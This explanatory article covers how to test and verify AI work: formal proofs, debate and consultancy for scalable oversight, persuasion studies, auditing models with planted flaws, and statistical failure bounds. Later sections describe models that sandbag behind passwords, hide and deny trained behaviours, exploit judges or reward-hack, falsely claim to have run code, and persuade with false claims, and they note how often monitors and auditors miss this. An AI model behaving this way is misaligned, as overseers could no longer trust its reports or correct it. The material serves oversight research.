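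Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute the final theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code is harmless to a tester who only wants to know if the theorem is true, but a mathematician who reuses the paper's lemma can't rely on the code, because it supports only the weaker version.

For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 this gives −1, but the correct value is 1.) When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors. A model that keeps revising until Lean accepts the code will repair or replace a bad argument, but the original written proof stays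 wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can solve for all cases. Their result rules out an automatic translator that is perfect for every text, but it doesn't rule out a careful person checking one short statement.

That person can test the statement as well as read it. Before using a formal definition of "the number of primes below n", a tester can ask for a proof that it gives 25 for n = 100. No such proof exists if the definition wrongly includes the number 1. Two people can also formalise the claim separately and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. This catches slips but not a misunderstanding they share.

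### Verified software and hardware

Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program meets its specification. The first widely noted example, in 2009, was seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took some 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years of work. The proof assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly. Because such a proof concerns only the code, the method also works when an AI model writes the program.

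Testing has since confirmed that such proofs are strong and that their assumptions matter. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues used Csmith to test 11 compilers and found that every one sometimes produced wrong code. One of them, CompCert, has a formal proof for most of its parts. Its few faults were in the parts without a proof, and about six years of processor time revealed none in the verified parts.

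Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers and found 16 bugs. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about things like files and network messages. A tester should therefore concentrate ordinary tests on the proof's assumptions.

Chip designers have a strong reason to use proofs because they can't easily correct a chip after manufacture. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that verification takes 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. One common method, equivalence checking, proves that two versions of a circuit behave identically, such as the versions before and after an automatic optimisation. This is like comparing a system with a reference implementation, except that the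 proof covers every input.

Proving other properties can be much harder, because a circuit with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Most checking therefore still relies on simulation. Language models can now write the properties, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a property can pass the tools' checks without capturing what the designers intended. For example, if a mistake in the set-up prevents any request from arriving, the rule "every request receives a reply within three cycles" still holds, and the tool reports success.

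### Tasks without a known certificate

Even a precise claim can have a certificate that is too long to check. A chess engine can prove that White can force checkmate in three moves by listing White's answer to every possible reply. If Black has 30 legal moves each time, a computer can easily check the resulting 900 lines of play. A forced checkmate in ten moves would need about 20 trillion lines. A score of +0.4 is even harder to prove, because with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and nobody has defined what would make "+0.4" true.

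Advice and strategy have the same problem. Suppose a model advises a company to open a branch in Brazil. A program can check the quoted tax rules and the cost calculations, and the company can later compare the sales forecast with actual sales. But no certificate can prove that the model gave each consideration the right weight or included every important one. Checking the details can mislead, because a recommendation with 40 verified quotations looks well supported even if the model chose them selectively.

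Even in mathematics, research judgement still can't be certified. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it is interesting or that anyone can learn from the proof. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, dismissed some of OpenAI's manuscripts as AI slop. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, although mathematicians believed it was technically correct. A person still has to judge whether a result is interesting or instructive, perhaps by questioning the system about its reasons.

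## Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

A company that asks a model whether to open a branch in Brazil gets no certificate that would let it check the answer, and it may have to wait years for the outcome. Someone has to read the recommendation and decide whether to accept it. That person is the test oracle, even if the model draws on far more information about Brazilian taxes, wages and customers than they have.

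Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap between AI and human ability widens, so they plan to have AI systems help oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

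### Four kinds of help

A machine-written critique lists possible faults in a piece of work, such as double-counted customers in a sales forecast. A person then looks up each point and decides whether the fault is real. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that explanations supporting an answer can have the opposite effect. In a 2024 study they cite, a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

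Decomposition means splitting the work into parts that people can check separately. One person might check the tax calculation, another the rents, and a third whether the conclusion follows. If 20 people each judge their part correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. In a 2020 experiment, Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The list of parts can also be incomplete, so a risk such as the exchange rate may go unchecked.

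In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person reads the arguments and picks a winner. If one model says that a lease allows the company to leave after a year, and the other quotes a clause that forbids it, the person only has to read that clause. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to expose.

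The person can also question one model repeatedly, asking where a figure comes from and then what assumption lies behind it. Experimenters often assign the model a side to argue. They call this setup consultancy and usually compare debate with it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the consultant argues for the right answer in half of the cases and for the wrong one in the rest. It also cites a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

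### Testing the help

To test one of these procedures, researchers need questions that are too hard for the judges but whose answers experts know. They give the questions to non-experts, with and without help, and calculate how much of the gap between non-experts and experts the help closes:

(assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy).

If non-experts get 60% right alone and 75% with help, and experts get 90%, the help has closed half of the gap.

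Bowman and colleagues ran an early test in which people could chat with an unreliable model while answering questions. The participants did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without its help.

The early results for debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. But a 2024 study found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no such advantage. A 2026 study found that without hidden information, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

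### Judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judge said whether a claim was true, spent three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources.

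Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. If the experts' verdicts count as 100% accurate, debate closed about 19% of the gap between the judges and the experts. Mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

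The judges often followed the consultant. They were right in 84% of the sessions where it argued for the truth, but in only 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood (calculated by combining the study's figures). When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half gave it up.

The overall scores can mislead a tester because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half of the time is much less reliable than many models people use. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, that judges perform as they did in the study, and that debate works equally well on right and wrong answers.

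| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | Right answers rejected, out of 900 | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Consultancy | 63 | 145 | 7.7% |
| Debate | 30 | 269 | 4.5% |

Accepting everything gives the most correct verdicts (900), followed by consultancy (792) and debate (701). But debate catches 70 of the wrong answers, while consultancy catches only 37. Debate is the better test if a false pass does much more harm than a false alarm.

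### Judges of unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person read one debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

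The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise with debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but the judges were choosing between two answers, so they finished less than 8 points above random guessing. They also started lower than the consultancy group and had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, each group probably had about 80 to 90 people, so the 9-point difference between the two final scores could easily be chance.

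After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different aspect of the topic, to see whether a corrected belief would carry over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They say the benefit transfers, but their statistical test doesn't support that (p = 1.0).

Using several judges looks more promising. A weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion is risky because, in panels of similar judges, members of a correct minority gave up their answers more often than members of a wrong minority. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Collecting each judge's verdict before any discussion seems safer.

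Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop may be due to chance. A model judge may also share the debaters' mistakes.

### When the model gets further ahead

A procedure that works with today's model may fail with a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how an overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in ability. Language models played both sides of four games:

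- In debate, a judge tries to pick the debater who is defending the right answer.
- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them.
- In the backdoor game, an inspector looks for a harmful behaviour that another model has hidden in a program.
- In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping, and a third model decides what happens.

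Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They used the Elo system from chess, in which an overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers. On their main set of debate questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped attackers more than inspectors, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers.

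Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with an 80% chance each give 64%. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of stages, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
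| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites debate's success rate as the highest of the four games. That comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who picks at random is right half of the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. At this gap, debate's success rate is barely above half.

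These figures come from simplified games between models that researchers had told to behave deceptively, so they don't predict how well people would do. But the estimated success rates generally fell as the gap grew. Testers should therefore reassess the judges whenever a stronger model replaces the one they were judging.

### How much a passed check proves

A debate judge may end up with little more than an impression of who argued better. Zhang and colleagues propose questioning a single model in a way that doesn't depend on such impressions. Their method is based on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful prover has to convince a much weaker verifier. Blum and Kannan's test with secretly shuffled networks works in a similar way. The usual theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues allow for a human verifier who sometimes does.

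In the main example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that no speaker's sessions overlap. The organiser then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails regardless of the model's answer.

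Each check has two error bounds:

- A correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q.
- The person performs the check incorrectly with probability at most 1 − c, so they perform it correctly with probability at least c.

A false claim is sure to fail when the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim passes is therefore at most

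1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying these chances over several checks gives an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes them all. The person decides in advance how much risk to accept, stops checking when the limit falls to that level, and rejects the claim if any check fails. The limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time (q = 0.5), as one trial of Freivalds' matrix check does, and the person wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a false claim. Suppose also that the model always supplies the evidence needed to check a true claim.

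| Person performs each check correctly | A false claim passes one check, at most | Checks needed | A false claim is accepted, at most | A true claim is accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 50.5% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 90% | 55% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |

The person's mistakes matter mostly when a claim is true, because a single mistake can lead them to reject it. Adding checks lets fewer false claims pass, but it also gives the person more chances to reject a true one.

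Random checks are also a poor choice when each one covers very little. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks only one, a random check exposes the conflict 1% of the time. At c = 0.9, the person needs 332 passed checks to get the risk below 5%. Going through the whole list twice takes only 200 checks and, with the same c, reduces the risk to 1%.

Splitting up a review helps when the complete check is too demanding for a person. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices by hand with performing five of Freivalds' checks for the same total effort. Multiplying correctly would expose any error, but they assume a person does so only 93.8% of the time, so a false claim could pass up to 6.2% of the time. The five small checks reduce this limit to 3.3%, which meets the 5% target. The full multiplication also meets the target if it is half as mentally demanding as they assumed.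 The advantage of splitting therefore depends on how people perform, which nobody has yet measured for these checks.

The bounds must also hold for every answer the model could give, including an accurate answer worded to confuse the reader. A person's average error rate in practice sessions is not enough to show this. The method also needs a claim that is definitely true or false and a check with a known chance of exposing an error. The Brazil recommendation has neither, though some of the calculations behind it might.

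Questioning without such checks can fail on hard material. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku may have known too little to choose useful questions or judge the replies, and a person who knew too little could have the same trouble.

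### Models that persuade better than experts

All four procedures would be much safer if people could tell when a model was misleading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence against relying on people to do this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

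Models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters still shifted opinions less after practising against the model that had beaten them. In another experiment, a model increased charity donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

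The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made a model write replies as short and slow as the debaters', the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05). A judge who finds an argument convincing therefore has little evidence that it is accurate.

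Defenders of debate can fairly reply that these people heard only one side, and on policy questions that often have no right answer. The experiments resemble consultancy more than debate, where an equally persuasive opponent can point out a false claim. But if true and false claims are equally persuasive, two equally good debaters may still leave the judge guessing unless the judge can check something they disagree about.

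A tester can also limit the length and speed of the model's replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in one experiment. This removes the model's advantage over expert debaters, but the model is still as persuasive as they are. Waiting for the effect on opinions to fade isn't practical, because it took five to ten months to fall from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a tester usually needs a verdict much sooner.

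### When a model learns from the verdicts

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, where mistakes can have larger effects. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyse training as a long series of debates. After each debate, the debaters learn which answer the judge favoured, but not which answer was right.

The paper proves that, for some problems, a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers. Suppose the best learner makes at most d mistakes in total when the judge is perfect. If the judge gets k debates wrong, every learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. For d = 10 and k = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every guess, 100 wrong answers in the feedback would lead to only about 140 mistakes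 on a similarly difficult problem, again ignoring constants.

Competition between the debaters can also let mistakes persist. If a debater wins with a wrong answer because its opponent missed the flaw, it has no reason to change. In one constructed problem, competing debaters can be wrong in half of the rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

These proofs show that such problems exist, but typical training may go better. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI system's feedback. They also cite one in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

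The result also doesn't apply directly to testing a finished model. If the model doesn't learn from the verdicts, a judge's mistake in one debate causes one false pass or one false alarm. The tester still needs to know how often judges err on the kind of work under review, and can estimate this by planting faults in some of the work the judges see.

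## What a clean test record proves

Suppose a judge reviews 200 reports by a model and finds no faults. The reports may be sound, or the judge may be missing most of the faults. A tester can learn more by mixing in 20 reports that contain known errors. The clean record is good evidence about the other 200 reports if the judge catches 19 of these, but very weak evidence if the judge catches only 3.

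The number of tests matters as well. A judge who never misses a fault but has seen only 20 reports can't rule out a fault that affects one report in 50.

### Measuring tests with planted faults

In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described mutation testing, a way to measure the quality of a program's tests. A tool creates a "mutant" by making one small change to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests again. If at least one test fails, the tests have caught the mutant. The tool repeats this with many mutants and reports the share that the tests caught.

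Suppose the prime counter's only test checks that it finds 25 primes below 100. A mutant that also counts the limit itself still answers 25, because 100 isn't prime, so the test misses it. The tester can catch this mutant by adding a test with a limit of 97, where the right answer is 24 but the mutant answers 25. Other mutants survive because the change doesn't affect the answers. If a mutant only tries more divisors than necessary, every answer stays right and no test could catch it.

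Mutants are a reasonable though imperfect substitute for real faults in ordinary code. In 2014, Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73% of them, adding a test that exposed the fault also increased the number of mutants caught.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults and also find 30 real ones. If they catch real faults at the same 60% rate, there were about 50 real faults, and about 20 remain. But 20 planted faults give only a rough detection rate, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. Those two rates correspond to about 53 and 7 remaining faults. The calculation also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

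### Audits of models with hidden flaws

Changing one of the billions of weights in a language model usually has no visible effect, so researchers plant a flaw by training the model to have it. Auditors then try to find the flaw without being told what it is. When Marks and colleagues did this with four teams in 2025, three discovered the model's hidden objective.

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat a contest without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the same hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

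A harder contest concerned sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team train five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and labeled all three harmless models as sandbagging. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models, but they classified only two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

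The auditors found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. This sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A tester who only needs to know what a model can do could train it this way before measuring, without settling whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that hides its abilities for reasons of its own may be harder to restore than one whose abilities are unlocked by a password.

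Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

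| What the agent could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a second model that wrote varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and records of another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, and answers after altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent worse because it followed false leads. In its "honest" answers, the model often confessed to faults it didn't have. A good tool could help a lot, though. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by chatting alone. When a tool made the target write the user's side of a conversation, the target invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

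A stronger agent might do better than Haiku 4.5. But allowing ten guesses makes the results look better. Also, all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as an auditor of both sound and flawed models. Liu and Yang trained eight sound models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor such as age, and the rest had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could see only the model's predictions.

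It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversal. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the models without a planted flaw. Across all the models, 60% of the checkable reports failed the check. Most of these described real irregularities too small to pass, but 15% of all checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A program can check each report against the model's predictions, so a person only needs to read the ones that pass.

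### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

Researchers plant flaws that they can describe, and they sometimes tell the auditor what to look for. Liu and Yang named the three kinds of flaw in their instructions, and a simple script written to detect those kinds found all 24 flaws. The flaws were also large. One that shifted the predictions for a group of patients could lower a predicted risk from 20% to 8%.

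Planting a flaw by training can also leave clues that a natural flaw wouldn't. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took 33 models trained on narrow topics and compared each one's internal activity with that of the original model as both read the first few words of unrelated text. The difference often revealed the topic of the training. An agent with access to this difference was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these clues.

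The way researchers train a flaw into a model therefore affects the detection rate. In AuditBench, some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% with the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in medical models with a planted gender bias. A tool that reads internal activity detected less of the bias in models that kept more of the original model's chat quality (a correlation of −0.40).

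Planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones because researchers often train the model to deny them, while a model with an accidental flaw may have had no such training. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so a detection rate from planted flaws is only a rough guide to natural ones.

A few methods have had some success with natural flaws. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples that openly show a suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour tends to learn it more easily. They tried this on Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. Only a large search finds prompts that trigger this claim. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, Qwen3.6 reached 64% of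 the level of false claims that full training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the same search had found. The auditor still has to guess which behaviour to test, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Redwood Research argues that a clean assessment before release is evidence of a model's good behaviour only if the assessment reliably detects bad behaviour. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden flaw, and an audit finds 58% of such flaws and raises no false alarms. On average, 4.2 flawed models and 90 sound ones pass, so a model that passes has a 4.5% chance of being flawed, down from 10% before the audit. If the audit found only 22% of the flaws, the chance would be 8%.

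### Searching for failures instead of sampling

Random testing is inefficient for finding rare failures. If an aircraft's collision avoidance system fails in one encounter in a million, a tester has to simulate about three million random encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Adaptive stress testing is a deliberate search for failures, like the search for chess positions that an engine rates inconsistently.

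Lee and colleagues (2015) used a search algorithm to test a prototype system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A simulated encounter depends on many chance events, such as how quickly the pilot responds. The algorithm builds a sequence of these events step by step. It scores sequences higher if they bring the aircraft closer together and if they are more likely in real flight, then explores variations of the best ones. The score includes likelihood because engineers learn little about the system from a collision in which everyone makes an absurd mistake.

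The search found near-collisions more effectively than random simulation did, and the near-collisions it found were more likely to occur. According to Stanford AI Lab, the algorithm had no access to the simulator's internal state and could control the simulator only through the seed of its random-number generator. An outside tester can therefore use the method on a system whose maker wants to keep the design secret.

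Failures found by searching don't directly give a failure rate, because the search makes them more common than they are in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this if the tester knows how much more often a situation occurs in the tests than in real use. Suppose a strong gust occurs in 0.1% of real flights, but the tester includes one in half of 10,000 simulated flights. If the system fails in 100 of the 5,000 flights with a gust, its failure rate in gusts is 2%. Gusts would then cause failures in 0.1% × 2% of real flights, or 20 in a million. With ordinary sampling, 10,000 flights would include about ten with a gust, and the system would probably not fail in any of those ten.

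### The strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Work on the board game Go in 2022 and 2023 showed how much a search for weaknesses can find in a system with an excellent record. KataGo, an open-source program, had learned from millions of games against itself and played far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

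The first successful adversary exploited a detail of the scoring rules, and critics doubted that it had exposed a weakness in KataGo's play. A later adversary beat KataGo in more than 97% of games without exploiting that detail. It let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The adversary otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo in February 2023.

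KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for several rounds. The other used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries won 78% to 91% of their games against the defended programs, mostly with variations on the ring.

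Millions of ordinary games did not expose the weakness because neither player was trying to create such a position. After developers repair a failure, rerunning the old attack is a weak test, so the tester has to search the repaired system for attacks again.

A search may find nothing because there was nothing to find or because the tester looked in the wrong places, and it is hard to tell which. Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure the tester can then be that the system is safe.

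### Why code coverage doesn't carry over

For ordinary code, coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests ran, partly shows what a clean test record proves. If the tests never ran the branch of a payment program that handles refunds, the tester knows to test refunds next. This helps because each branch usually corresponds to a rule that a programmer wrote.

A typical image-recognition network performs the same list of calculations on every photograph, with different numbers. One photograph can therefore run every line of its code, so 100% code coverage shows almost nothing. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a chosen level. But a unit often helps recognise several unrelated things, so it doesn't correspond to a rule the way a branch in ordinary code does. In 2020, Harel-Canada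 and colleagues found that tests designed to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects and used less natural images.

Counting combinations of active units would be more informative but is infeasible. A hundred units that can each be on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations, and large networks have far more units.

Testers can still measure how well their tests cover the situations in which people will use the system. Suppose a model handles 20 types of task in 10 languages with 5 levels of permission. That makes 1,000 combinations, but 200 well-chosen tests can include every pair, such as each task in each language. Measuring coverage shows which situations nobody has tested, but it doesn't justify extending a result to untested inputs in the same situation.

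### The 3/n bound

A tester who samples runs at random from real use can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how the system works.

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each run. The chance that n independent runs are all free of failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% bound, the tester finds the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

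(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The true rate may be far lower than the bound.

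This calculation assumes that the test notices every failure. If it detects only a share d of them, each run reveals a failure with probability p × d. Replacing p with p × d in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(nd).

| Clean runs | Test detects every failure | Test detects 60% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

With a detection rate of 60%, 3,000 clean runs are compatible with up to about 1,700 failures in a million uses.

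Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before testers could say with 95% confidence that the cars do no worse.

### What the bound assumes

The bound holds only under these conditions:

- The test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use, and the system behaves the same way in both settings.
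- The runs are independent of one another.
- The system doesn't change during the tests or afterwards.
- The detection rate is right for the failures that matter.
- The tester counts every run, including any that failed before a repair.

Language model tests often violate the second condition, because testers generate many similar prompts or repeat the same one. If 3,000 runs consist of 300 prompts with ten runs each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the runs give about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 545, independent runs. The bound then rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. Liu and Yang made this kind of correction in their audit, counting 72 runs as 24 because the three runs on each model always agreed.

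An average detection rate can also be misleading. Suppose a judge catches every obvious failure but only 20% of subtle ones. If half of the planted faults are subtle, the measured rate is 60%. But if all the system's real failures are subtle, the bound after 3,000 clean runs is 3 / (3,000 × 0.2), or 0.5%, three times the bound calculated from the measured rate. Testers should plant several kinds of fault and calculate a bound for each. The detection rate is also uncertain. If the judge caught 12 of 20 planted faults, a cautious tester would use the lower end of the rate's confidence interval, 36%, which gives a bound of about 0.28%.

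If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, for a test that detects every failure. If the developer then repairs the fault, the repaired program is a different system and needs 3,000 new runs without a failure to support the 0.1% bound. The 2,999 clean runs of the old program don't count toward that total.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than one failure in a thousand uses. For functions whose failure could bring down an airliner, the usual target is no more than one failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that ordinary testing can't demonstrate this. By the 3/n rule, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Even 10,000 copies running continuously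 would need 34 years, and the test would have to start over after any change to the software.

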